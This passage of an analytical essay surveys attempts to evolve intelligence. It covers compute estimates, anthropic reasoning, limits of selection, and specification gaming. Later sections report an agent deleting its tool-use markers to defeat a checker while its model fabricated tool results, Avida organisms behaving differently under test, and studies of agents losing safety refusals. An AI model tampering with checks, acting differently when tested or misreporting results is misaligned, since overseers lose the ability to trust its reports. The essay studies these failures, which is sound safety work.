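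The record since 2019 counts against Clune's plan as a forecast of how general AI would arrive. The strongest systems of 2026 came mainly from gradient training on human writing, with reinforcement learning added afterwards. People chose the networks' general design and learning rule, so the first two parts of the plan contributed little. The third part has done better, because reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks and developers increasingly use models to produce them. Because developers added reinforcement learning, it is hard to test Hughes and colleagues' 2024 prediction that larger models and more passive data would not be enough.

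One reply in support of Clune is that human writing is itself the product of an open-ended process, in which people built on one another's ideas for thousands of years. Language models are trained on the results without repeating the process. Their success shows that developers can reproduce many human abilities without open-ended evolution, provided that people have already gone through it and recorded the results. It does not show how a system can go beyond what people have recorded. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did so on some mathematical problems by combining a language model with selection, but people chose those problems and wrote the evaluators, which is the work that POET and XLand try to automate.

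## How much computation it would take to evolve a mind

The populations in Bejjani and colleagues' simulated worlds grew to about 60,000 agents. In nature, about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and animals with nervous systems have been evolving for more than half a billion years. Perhaps artificial evolution has not produced a mind simply because nobody has run it on a large enough scale. Several researchers have tried to estimate the scale needed. But even a perfect estimate of what evolution needed on Earth could understate what it would usually need, because minds may have evolved here partly by luck.

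### The argument from nature's success

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) thought that the existence of intelligent animals should make engineers confident about building intelligent machines. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. He reasoned that evolution and engineering work in much the same way, by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and building large things from smaller ones that already work. If evolution found a design, he argued, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly hard.

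In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) predicted truly smart machines by 2010 by comparing the pace of technology with that of evolution. He estimated that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Technology had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980. At 30 years per stage instead of 300 million, technology was moving ten million times faster. The predicted date was too early, and an analogy between two short lists of milestones was not strong evidence for it.

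Moravec blamed the slow progress of the 1970s mostly on hardware, which he thought was up to a million times too slow. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argues nearly the opposite, that even a billion times more processing power might not produce human-level intelligence without better ideas, and that the computers of the time might reach it if programmed well enough.

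In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later reduced the argument to two premises: that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, and that if evolution could do this, people can probably do it too, within centuries. Engineers should be faster because they have foresight, which evolution lacks. He concedes that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed a history too complex to copy, or "an enormous amount of luck".

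In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments that people had conflated. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success suggests workable designs for intelligence are not too rare, so engineers can be expected to find one by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will become fast enough to repeat the selection that produced humans.

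The argument from problem difficulty assumes that engineers can solve whatever blind evolution can solve. Shulman and Bostrom note that support for this assumption has to come from outside the argument, and that anyone with enough faith in engineers would not need evolution as evidence. The AI systems of 2026 provide some support, but because they learnt from human writing, they provide little evidence about how hard it is to create intelligence from scratch. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is easier to check, because it depends on how much computation it would take to evolve a mind, which one can try to calculate.

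### The cost of repeating evolution

Testing variants is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and testing an animal's intelligence means simulating its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals.

1. They took 10¹⁹ insects and gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, giving 10²⁵.
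2. They assumed that nervous systems had been evolving for a billion years, and that the simulation should finish in one year. It must then run a billion times faster than life.
3. They multiplied by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOPS is the number of these per second.

The neuron count is a high estimate, because most small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Humans add little to it, since all human brains together had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons before agriculture, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

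The computation needed to simulate each neuron is far less certain. It depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry and shape matters for intelligence, which nobody knows. Multiplying the inputs that Shulman and Bostrom give produces the following figures.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹–3 × 10⁴² |
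| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments per neuron | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰–3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom's range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. Getting 10³¹ would require simulating a neuron with only one operation every 1,000 seconds. Correcting this strengthens their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, reaching the corrected lower end of 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ would take almost 190.

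A figure in FLOPS depends on the one-year deadline, whereas the total in FLOP does not, so the total is better for comparisons. The best-known one comes from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report tried to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. One of its six yardsticks, the "evolution anchor", is the computation done by all the nervous systems in human evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lay out the calculation:

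10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as small as a nematode, a tiny worm. She treated the resulting estimate as a soft upper limit and gave it a weight of 10 per cent in the forecast.

Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10⁴ FLOPS per worm is about 33 per neuron. At that rate, all the animals in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate would together need 10⁴³ FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's figure.

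The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times what the fastest computer of 2012 could have done in a year, but Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times larger than that run. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach the anchor in about 20 years, but the growth can't come from better hardware alone. Even if hardware kept getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, developers would also have to use more than a hundred billion times as much of it.

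### What could shrink the figure or raise it

Nobody would copy natural evolution exactly, because it wasn't directed at intelligence and mostly selected for other things, such as better immune systems and parasites that could evade them. Intelligence often wasn't even an advantage. A bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within a week has little time to benefit from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it doesn't use what one mutation reveals about similar ones. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, set a series of gradually harder tests and stop repeating known mistakes.

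The tests could also be much shorter than a lifetime. A fly that lives 30 days lives about 2.6 million seconds. If 26 simulated seconds were enough to tell a clever fly from a stupid one, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 100,000.

Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could be large, but they cannot say whether the total would fall by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the least detailed neuron models are good enough, the total before any savings is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cutting that by 10 orders still leaves about 60,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Cutting it by 25 leaves 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a laptop with a good graphics chip could do in a day. Many evolutionary experiments have used more than that without producing anything like a mind, so known methods clearly don't save 25 orders in this case. If only the most detailed models would do, a saving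 of 25 orders would leave 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs.

None of these figures includes the computation needed to simulate a physically realistic environment for the animals. Suppose the environment took as much computation as the brains in Cotra's estimate, about 10²⁵ FLOPS if the simulation ran in real time. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 2 × 10¹² FLOPS for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, roughly the power of a modest graphics card. A world with the detail of a good video game would therefore only double the total. But this would allow only 10,000 FLOPS per nematode, which is not much for simulating the soil it crawls through.

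The computation required rises steeply if the simulation has to include more detail. Ahuja and Schmidt collected published criticisms of the anchor and found estimates ranging from a negligible increase to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. They also tried to estimate an upper limit from the energy that sunlight supplies. Converting that energy at the efficiency of a human brain gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and at the efficiency of a whole human body 2 × 10⁴⁰. These limits are slightly below Cotra's figure, but they apply to the information processing that evolution itself performed, not to the computation needed to imitate it.

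Shulman and Bostrom doubt, probably rightly, that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. A mathematical puzzle takes almost no computation to simulate and can be made as hard as one likes. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulation, but robots cannot run faster than living things, so repeating the important steps could take millions of years. The problem with worlds that take little computation to simulate is that their inhabitants can run out of new things to evolve, as happened in Tierra and Avida. It is hard to estimate how little computation would be enough without knowing which features of the real world kept evolution going.

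### Only the winners ask

Even with enough computing power to simulate Earth's entire history, the simulation might produce no intelligent life. Suppose a billion planets have simple animals, and only one of them ever produces astronomers. Every astronomer lives on that planet and finds from its fossils that evolution produced intelligent life. Astronomers would find the same thing if evolution had done so on all billion planets. So the fact that evolution produced humans does not, by itself, show that it was likely to. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and their extreme case is a world in which intelligence evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

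The less likely evolution is to produce intelligence, the more Earths an engineer would have to simulate to get it. If one Earth in a million produces intelligence, the simulation must cover about a million Earths, which raises Cotra's figure from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list a published correction of up to a factor of a million. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could ever simulate enough Earths.

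How far the objection applies depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If you wake up in room 7, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that actually exists. A person in the heads world is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, while a person in the tails world has only a 1 per cent chance of it, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms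 favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is ½.

The self-indication assumption nearly eliminates the objection. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so easy evolution becomes up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than the extreme alternative. Shulman and Bostrom see why this might look suspicious, since it settles a biological question with hardly any biological evidence. The same assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, if there was any chance of that to begin with. Under the self-sampling assumption, with all evolved intelligent beings as the group, the existence of humans favours neither side. The evidence then has to come from something that would not be guaranteed to appear on a planet where intelligence evolved by luck.

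### What octopuses and crows can tell us

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own line of descent, not that clever animals evolved on other branches. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large brains, memory and the use of tools. Moravec describes a filmed octopus that, after many failed attempts, wrapped its arms round a sealed fishbowl and pulled out the cork to get at the lobster inside. Crows last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

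Suppose you initially give equal odds to two possibilities, that such animals evolve outside the observers' own ancestry on 1 per cent of inhabited planets and that they do so on all of them. Finding them on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times as probable as the first. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from worm-like animals to clever ones. Moravec's argument depends most on this stretch of history, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the cell, so they can skip much of what came before.

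The octopus does not support the rest of the argument. Nervous systems evolved only once, so octopuses, crows and humans all share whatever luck was involved. Their common ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes depended on such a feature. They evolved many times, but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the animals had inherited from a common ancestor.

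We also can't infer from crows' intelligence that the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence was easy. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human abilities, just as a chess program can beat any human without being close to general intelligence. Shulman lists three remaining possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, getting there from crow-level intelligence may be very hard, or the ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend. Finding a second species with human-level intelligence would help, but not finding one is only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, since the first may tend to take over the planet before another can appear.

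The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is a separate clue to how hard it is to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter considered "hard steps", evolutionary changes that would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n such steps in order, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them while habitable, the share that do so in the first 80 per cent of the habitable period is therefore 0.8ⁿ. Earth is roughly 80 per cent of the way through its own habitable period, since the Sun should make it uninhabitable in about a billion years.

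| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

Human evolution thus probably did not depend on hundreds of lucky breaks. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But the method estimates only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. On a planet where observers evolved, a step that normally takes ten billion years and one that normally takes a trillion will have taken about the same time, because planets where they took longer have no observers. One very hard step would make the simulation hopeless, unless engineers already know how to skip it.

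### What selection can learn

Some computer scientists have asked what selection can achieve in principle. In 2009 Leslie Valiant published a mathematical model of evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In the model, an organism meets many conditions, each with a best response, and its fitness is how often it gives that response. Each generation can test a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences. Valiant calls a kind of behaviour evolvable if selection can get close to the best version from any starting point, using numbers of generations, mutants and experiences that grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem with 100 inputs, effort that grows as the square of the number of inputs reaches a manageable 10,000 steps, but effort that doubles with every input reaches about 10³⁰ steps, which is unmanageable.

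Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable behaviours in this model are exactly those that a learner could find using only the correlation between each of its guesses and the right answers. This rules out parity functions. For example, the best response to a row of 100 randomly set switches might depend on whether an odd number of switches is on within some hidden group. As with the four-bit parity program, an organism that gets the group wrong by even one switch is right only half the time. There are about 10³⁰ possible groups, and all but the correct one score the same, so selection cannot favour organisms that are closer to the right group.

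The problem is easy for a learner that can look at individual cases instead of an average score. Each case gives one equation about which switches belong to the group, and a little over 100 cases are usually enough to identify the whole group.

For parity, Feldman's result assumes that the settings are random, the target stays fixed and fitness measures only average agreement. If fitness also rewarded getting the parity right for the first relevant switch, then for the first two, and so on, selection could add the switches one at a time, much as rewards for simpler functions let Avida's programs evolve EQU. The theorem also covers only behaviour that evolution has to build in directly, so it doesn't rule out the evolution of an animal that can learn algebra and work out the hidden group for itself.

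### Peaks that are too far away

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a landscape where height is fitness. A population can take too long to reach even a local peak, a variant that no single mutation can improve, though biologists often assume it gets there soon. For example, strings of three bits could have the following fitness values.

| String | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 010 | 100 | 101 |
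|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A population at 000 is only two mutations away from the peak at 110, but both direct routes pass through a string with zero fitness, either 010 or 100. The only uphill route takes four steps, through 001, 011 and 111. With more bits, such detours can grow exponentially, until a population would need longer than the age of the universe to reach a peak, even though every step is an improvement.

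Natural landscapes may be simpler than that contrived one, but Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that one kind of simplicity doesn't help. He used a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and that of a few other genes. With just two others per gene, finding a local peak is as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class have no efficient solution. If they are right, no evolutionary process can always reach a local peak in a reasonable time, whatever its population size, mutation rate or use of sex, within reasonable limits.

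The proof concerns the worst landscapes that the model allows and assumes that they don't change. It doesn't show that typical landscapes are this hard, or that the ones leading to intelligence are. The difficulty also has a benefit, because a population that cannot reach a peak doesn't get stuck on one and can keep improving for a very long time. However, those improvements may never produce a new ability.

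### How much a generation can learn

A third limit concerns information. Shulman and Bostrom mention an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Testing 10⁴⁰ random strings is just enough to find one particular string of about 133 bits. A genome holds billions of bits, so evolution must have built up that information gradually.

Selection can add only a limited amount of information per generation. If the better half of a population survives, that amount is roughly one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question about which variants are fitter. Choosing the single best of 1,024 variants gives at most 10 bits, and choosing the best of 1,048,576 gives at most 20, so testing about a thousand times as many variants only doubles the maximum.

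Sex can speed up evolution. The physicist David MacKay calculated how fast a population can gain information in a simple model where each gene is either good or bad and fitness is the number of good ones. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. When parents mix their genes, it can gain about as many bits per generation as the square root of the number of genes, or around 100 for 10,000 genes. Selection can then act on many genes at once, because good ones from different parents end up in the same child. The model assumes that each gene helps or harms on its own, so the advantage may be smaller when genes work only in combination, as lines of code usually do.

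These limits suggest that an artificial search should evolve a short learning rule, which would take far fewer generations than evolving billions of separate weights. Human evolution did something similar. The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so it has to encode instructions for growing a brain that learns most of what it knows. But testing a learning rule requires letting it learn, which takes computation. If each test took as much as training Grok 4, 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for 200 trillion tests, and 10³⁰ FLOP for only 2,000.

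## When selection rewards something other than what was wanted

More computation lets a search test more variants, but it doesn't change what the tests measure. People use an evaluator's score as a stand-in for what they want, such as a robot that can walk or a program without faults. Selection favours anything that raises the score. If an unintended way to raise it is easier than the intended one, the search will probably find it first, and the variants that use it will take over the population. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

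### Loopholes in the fitness function

For years, researchers shared stories about this problem by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for such stories on mailing lists and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common source of surprises is probably a gap between what researchers measure and what they want, though a collection of the best stories cannot show how often evolution goes wrong.

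Karl Sims, whose creatures fought over a cube, also tried to evolve creatures that could walk. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to get further. When a tower ten metres tall topples, its centre moves five metres, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. Sims stopped rewarding falls by giving each creature time to settle before he began measuring its speed.

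Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which no longer rewarded motionless towers. Some creatures now evolved a long pole with a few large blocks on top. They fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and their scores were nearly ten times better although they never jumped.

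GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. A variant passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the evaluator, which handled missing files badly, then gave perfect scores to that variant and the other variants. This kind of flaw does more damage than an ordinary loophole, because selection cannot work when broken programs score as well as good ones. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the tests or forbidding certain actions.

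### Organisms that recognised a test

A tower or an empty list looks wrong to anyone who inspects it. Charles Ofria ran into a less visible problem with Avida. He was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates, and he didn't want the faster replication that organisms gain from certain tasks to obscure the effect he was looking for. He therefore tried to block every mutation that increased the replication rate:

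1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It put the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant returned to the population.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which confused Ofria. The test environment gave organisms the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal that plays dead in front of a predator. The system removed organisms whose mutations sped up replication on the test inputs, so a mutation that sped up replication only elsewhere was more likely to survive. This did not require any organism to understand that it was in a test.

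Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still went up. The organisms now performed the helpful tasks at random, only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p, and its descendants then benefit from the task a share p of the time. Ten tests in a row would let through only about one in 1,000 of the mutants that perform the task half the time, but 35 per cent of those that perform it one time in ten.

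Ofria finally solved the problem when he stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the population itself and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so organisms no longer had a special situation to recognise. But he knew exactly which property he wanted to forbid and could measure it in every organism all the time, advantages that developers of AI agents often lack.

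An agent is controllable only if it stays within its limits whether or not it is being tested. Very small programs failed that standard without anything like an intention to deceive. It was enough that the test determined which programs survived and that the programs could distinguish the test from their normal environment.

### Robots that hid the food

Concealment can also evolve when the observers are rivals. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, evolved the control networks of robots in a detailed physical simulation. The robots searched for food in groups of ten, in a square arena three metres wide. Both the food and a poison gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the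 poison. Each robot could also flash a blue light visible to the others. Flashing carried no penalty, but only eight of the ten robots could fit round the food. The best fifth of 1,000 robots reproduced, and their offspring formed new groups at random, so robots in a group were not close relatives.

At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, more blue light came from near it, and other robots started to follow the light. The light was the best guide to the food's location at generation 16. After that, selection favoured robots that stayed dark near the food, because they attracted fewer competitors. In the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never flashed there.

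The robots never fully concealed the food, and 11.2 per cent of them still flashed more than half the time when near it. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to selection against flashing near food, which weakened as it succeeded. When the lights carry little information, robots respond less to them, so a robot that flashes near food loses less. Eventually mutation produces new flashing robots about as fast as selection removes them. In one experiment, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots near the food then flashed 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, but more of them were at the food, so the lights provided just as much information.

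These robots, sometimes cited as an example of evolved deception, mostly did something closer to withholding information than to lying. They did, however, flash less near the food than near the poison. Light played no part in the fitness function, which rewarded time near food. Limited space there was enough to make hiding the food's location advantageous.

### An agent that removed the check

Avida's organisms needed many generations of small mutations to get round a test, but a language model can do it in one edit. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up the results of a tool it had never run, including reports that all tests had passed.

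The agent's code put markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool, and a checking program lowered the agent's score. On each of three programming tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations. An agent with no imitations could earn up to 1 more point for actually using tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

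In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without tampering with the check. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed result when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Without markers, the checking program found no imitations, but the model still made up results.

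A search that looked only at the scores would have selected the second agent. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents during self-modification, and they report that tampering was more frequent when it was not hidden. Hiding it could not solve the problem, because the checker relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit. The edit looks like routine tidying, since it replaced the markers with a neater log format. It doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check, but the model's intent would not affect selection.

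### Losing what no score protects

In these cases, variants scored well without doing what the score was meant to measure. A score can also leave out something that was wanted. If it counts only finished tasks, selection does not preserve a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, which may disappear as a side effect of other changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of unintended harmful change "misevolution" and look for it in four parts of an agent.

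The first was the language model itself. Some systems train a model on tasks that it invents. The models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe when trained this way, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

Memory could have a larger effect. A programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, tried to fix software faults from a benchmark over three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without this summary, but only 54.4 per cent with it. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

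A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and apparently came to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. This result comes from one run with ten test questions at each stage, so it shows that a sudden change can happen, but not how often.

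Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the workflow, the order in which an agent carries out its steps, that solved the most programming problems. The winning workflow made three attempts at a problem and had the model produce a final answer from them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the design looked harmless. This was partly because the last step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious software tends to be the most dangerous.

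The last part covered tools, starting with 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where it was risky. For instance, a tool for unpacking files might later be used on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average across eight models, and in 76 per cent with GPT-4o, the worst of them. When agents considered adopting public software with malicious code hidden in it, the highest refusal rate of any model was only 7.3 per cent.

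The tool figures show that the models of 2025 were poor judges of software. They don't show any decay, because they don't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves. The word "evolution" is also used loosely here, since only the workflow experiment selected among competing variants, and it used a single model. The memory and training results are still relevant, because a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine can evolve agents that keep memories, and might one day let them retrain their models.

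### Does selecting behaviour fix an agent's goals?

Better tests can catch bad behaviour, but an agent may behave well in every test for the wrong reason. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn, within each lifetime, which objects were edible and which were poisonous. By accident, the experiment always presented food and poison in turn. Some successful networks ignored the objects almost completely and alternated between eating and not eating. As long as the pattern held, they acted exactly like networks that had learnt the difference, so selection could not favour one kind over the other. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

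*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar ambiguity about goals. Some networks may work by searching for actions that best serve an objective. Such a network has a behavioural objective, which a perfect observer would infer from its actions, and a mesa-objective, which its search uses. Because the training score depends only on actions, two networks with different mesa-objectives can get the same score in training and then act very differently in a new situation.

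Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but the people it produced want food, sex and company. In the past these desires led to children. People with contraception can now satisfy the desire for sex without having any. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

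Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares nevertheless gave it a central place in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, until technology produced Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them then became a large one. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies the argument to AI and concludes that constantly selecting systems that respond in a friendly way need not produce friendly systems.

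Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that natural selection gave people many simple motives, rather than the single desire to leave descendants, because our ancestors lacked the abstract reasoning needed to see how an action affects reproduction. The analogy is therefore weaker for language models, which can describe their developers' aims in detail before anyone selects them for good behaviour, although a model that can describe an aim may not pursue it.

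The best-known critic of the analogy is Quintin Pope. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacks the idea that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable in a way that leaves their good behaviour behind. Human abilities did grow suddenly, but Pope thinks this happened for reasons peculiar to evolution:

1. The animals of one generation learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of learning steps between them.
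2. They die, and what they learnt is lost.
3. The next generation inherits only slightly different genes and starts learning again.

Humans escaped this cycle when they began to pass on knowledge through culture, which preserved much of the kind of learning that earlier species had wasted. AI training already keeps what a network has learnt from one step to the next, so no similar gain is available. Pope therefore thinks a person's learning within one lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that people form many general goals in this way, not one narrow goal, and that training data contain plenty of examples of people pursuing complex goals.

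Someone who accepts Pope's comparison can still worry about goals. Suppose an engineer designing human brains 100,000 years ago wanted people to leave many descendants and chose which experiences would feel good. Food, warmth and sex would have been sensible choices. People would have learnt from these rewards throughout their lives, but their descendants would still have invented contraception. The engineer would have chosen rewards that matched the aim only in familiar conditions, and AI developers could do the same. Pope's list also separates selection from gradient descent less sharply than it might seem to, because evolution strategies use selection to estimate a gradient.

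Other critics think humans have turned out well by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence enormously increased human reproduction, and that nobody has found ruins of earlier intelligent species whose goals led them to extinction. The lack of ruins is weak evidence if human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Birth rates in many rich countries have also fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, so this success may not last. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects to the book's use of sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, as an example. Obesity harms fertility, so a sugar substitute may bring people closer to what natural selection favours.

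These disagreements are hard to settle because evolution has no aims. It succeeded if we say its goal was a large number of humans, but failed if we say its goal was for each human to try to have as many descendants as possible. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* questions the second reading, arguing that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target of selection. The traits that spread included hunger and sexual desire, which people still have.

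*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeding has a more encouraging record. Dogs descend from wolves that people bred for docility, and breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. Unlike natural selection, a breeder can watch the animals and change the criteria when something goes wrong, but only if the breeder notices the problem. Ofria and Zhang and colleagues also chose the criteria for selection, and their variants still got around the test.

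The human case shows that selecting for one outcome can produce agents who want other things. But it is a single case, and it provides little evidence about how likely this is in AI systems or how much harm it would do. Experiments on AI systems can provide more evidence about both.

### Creativity and control

In an open-ended process, the mismatch between what designers want and what selection rewards is partly deliberate. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman distinguish what the designers hope for, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In an ordinary search, designers at least try to reward what they hope for. Someone trying to evolve intelligence by open-ended search might reward only survival and reproduction, without rewarding intelligence directly. The designers influence the result about as indirectly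 as a regulator influences an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues also see a good side to the human example. A humanity that pursued only reproduction would eliminate art, justice and intellectual curiosity as inefficient, so much of what people value exists because they have other goals. A designer might therefore want agents that do more than the fitness function rewards. But nobody can say in advance what such agents would pursue, and restrictions tight enough to make them predictable could also prevent the discoveries that made open-ended search attractive.

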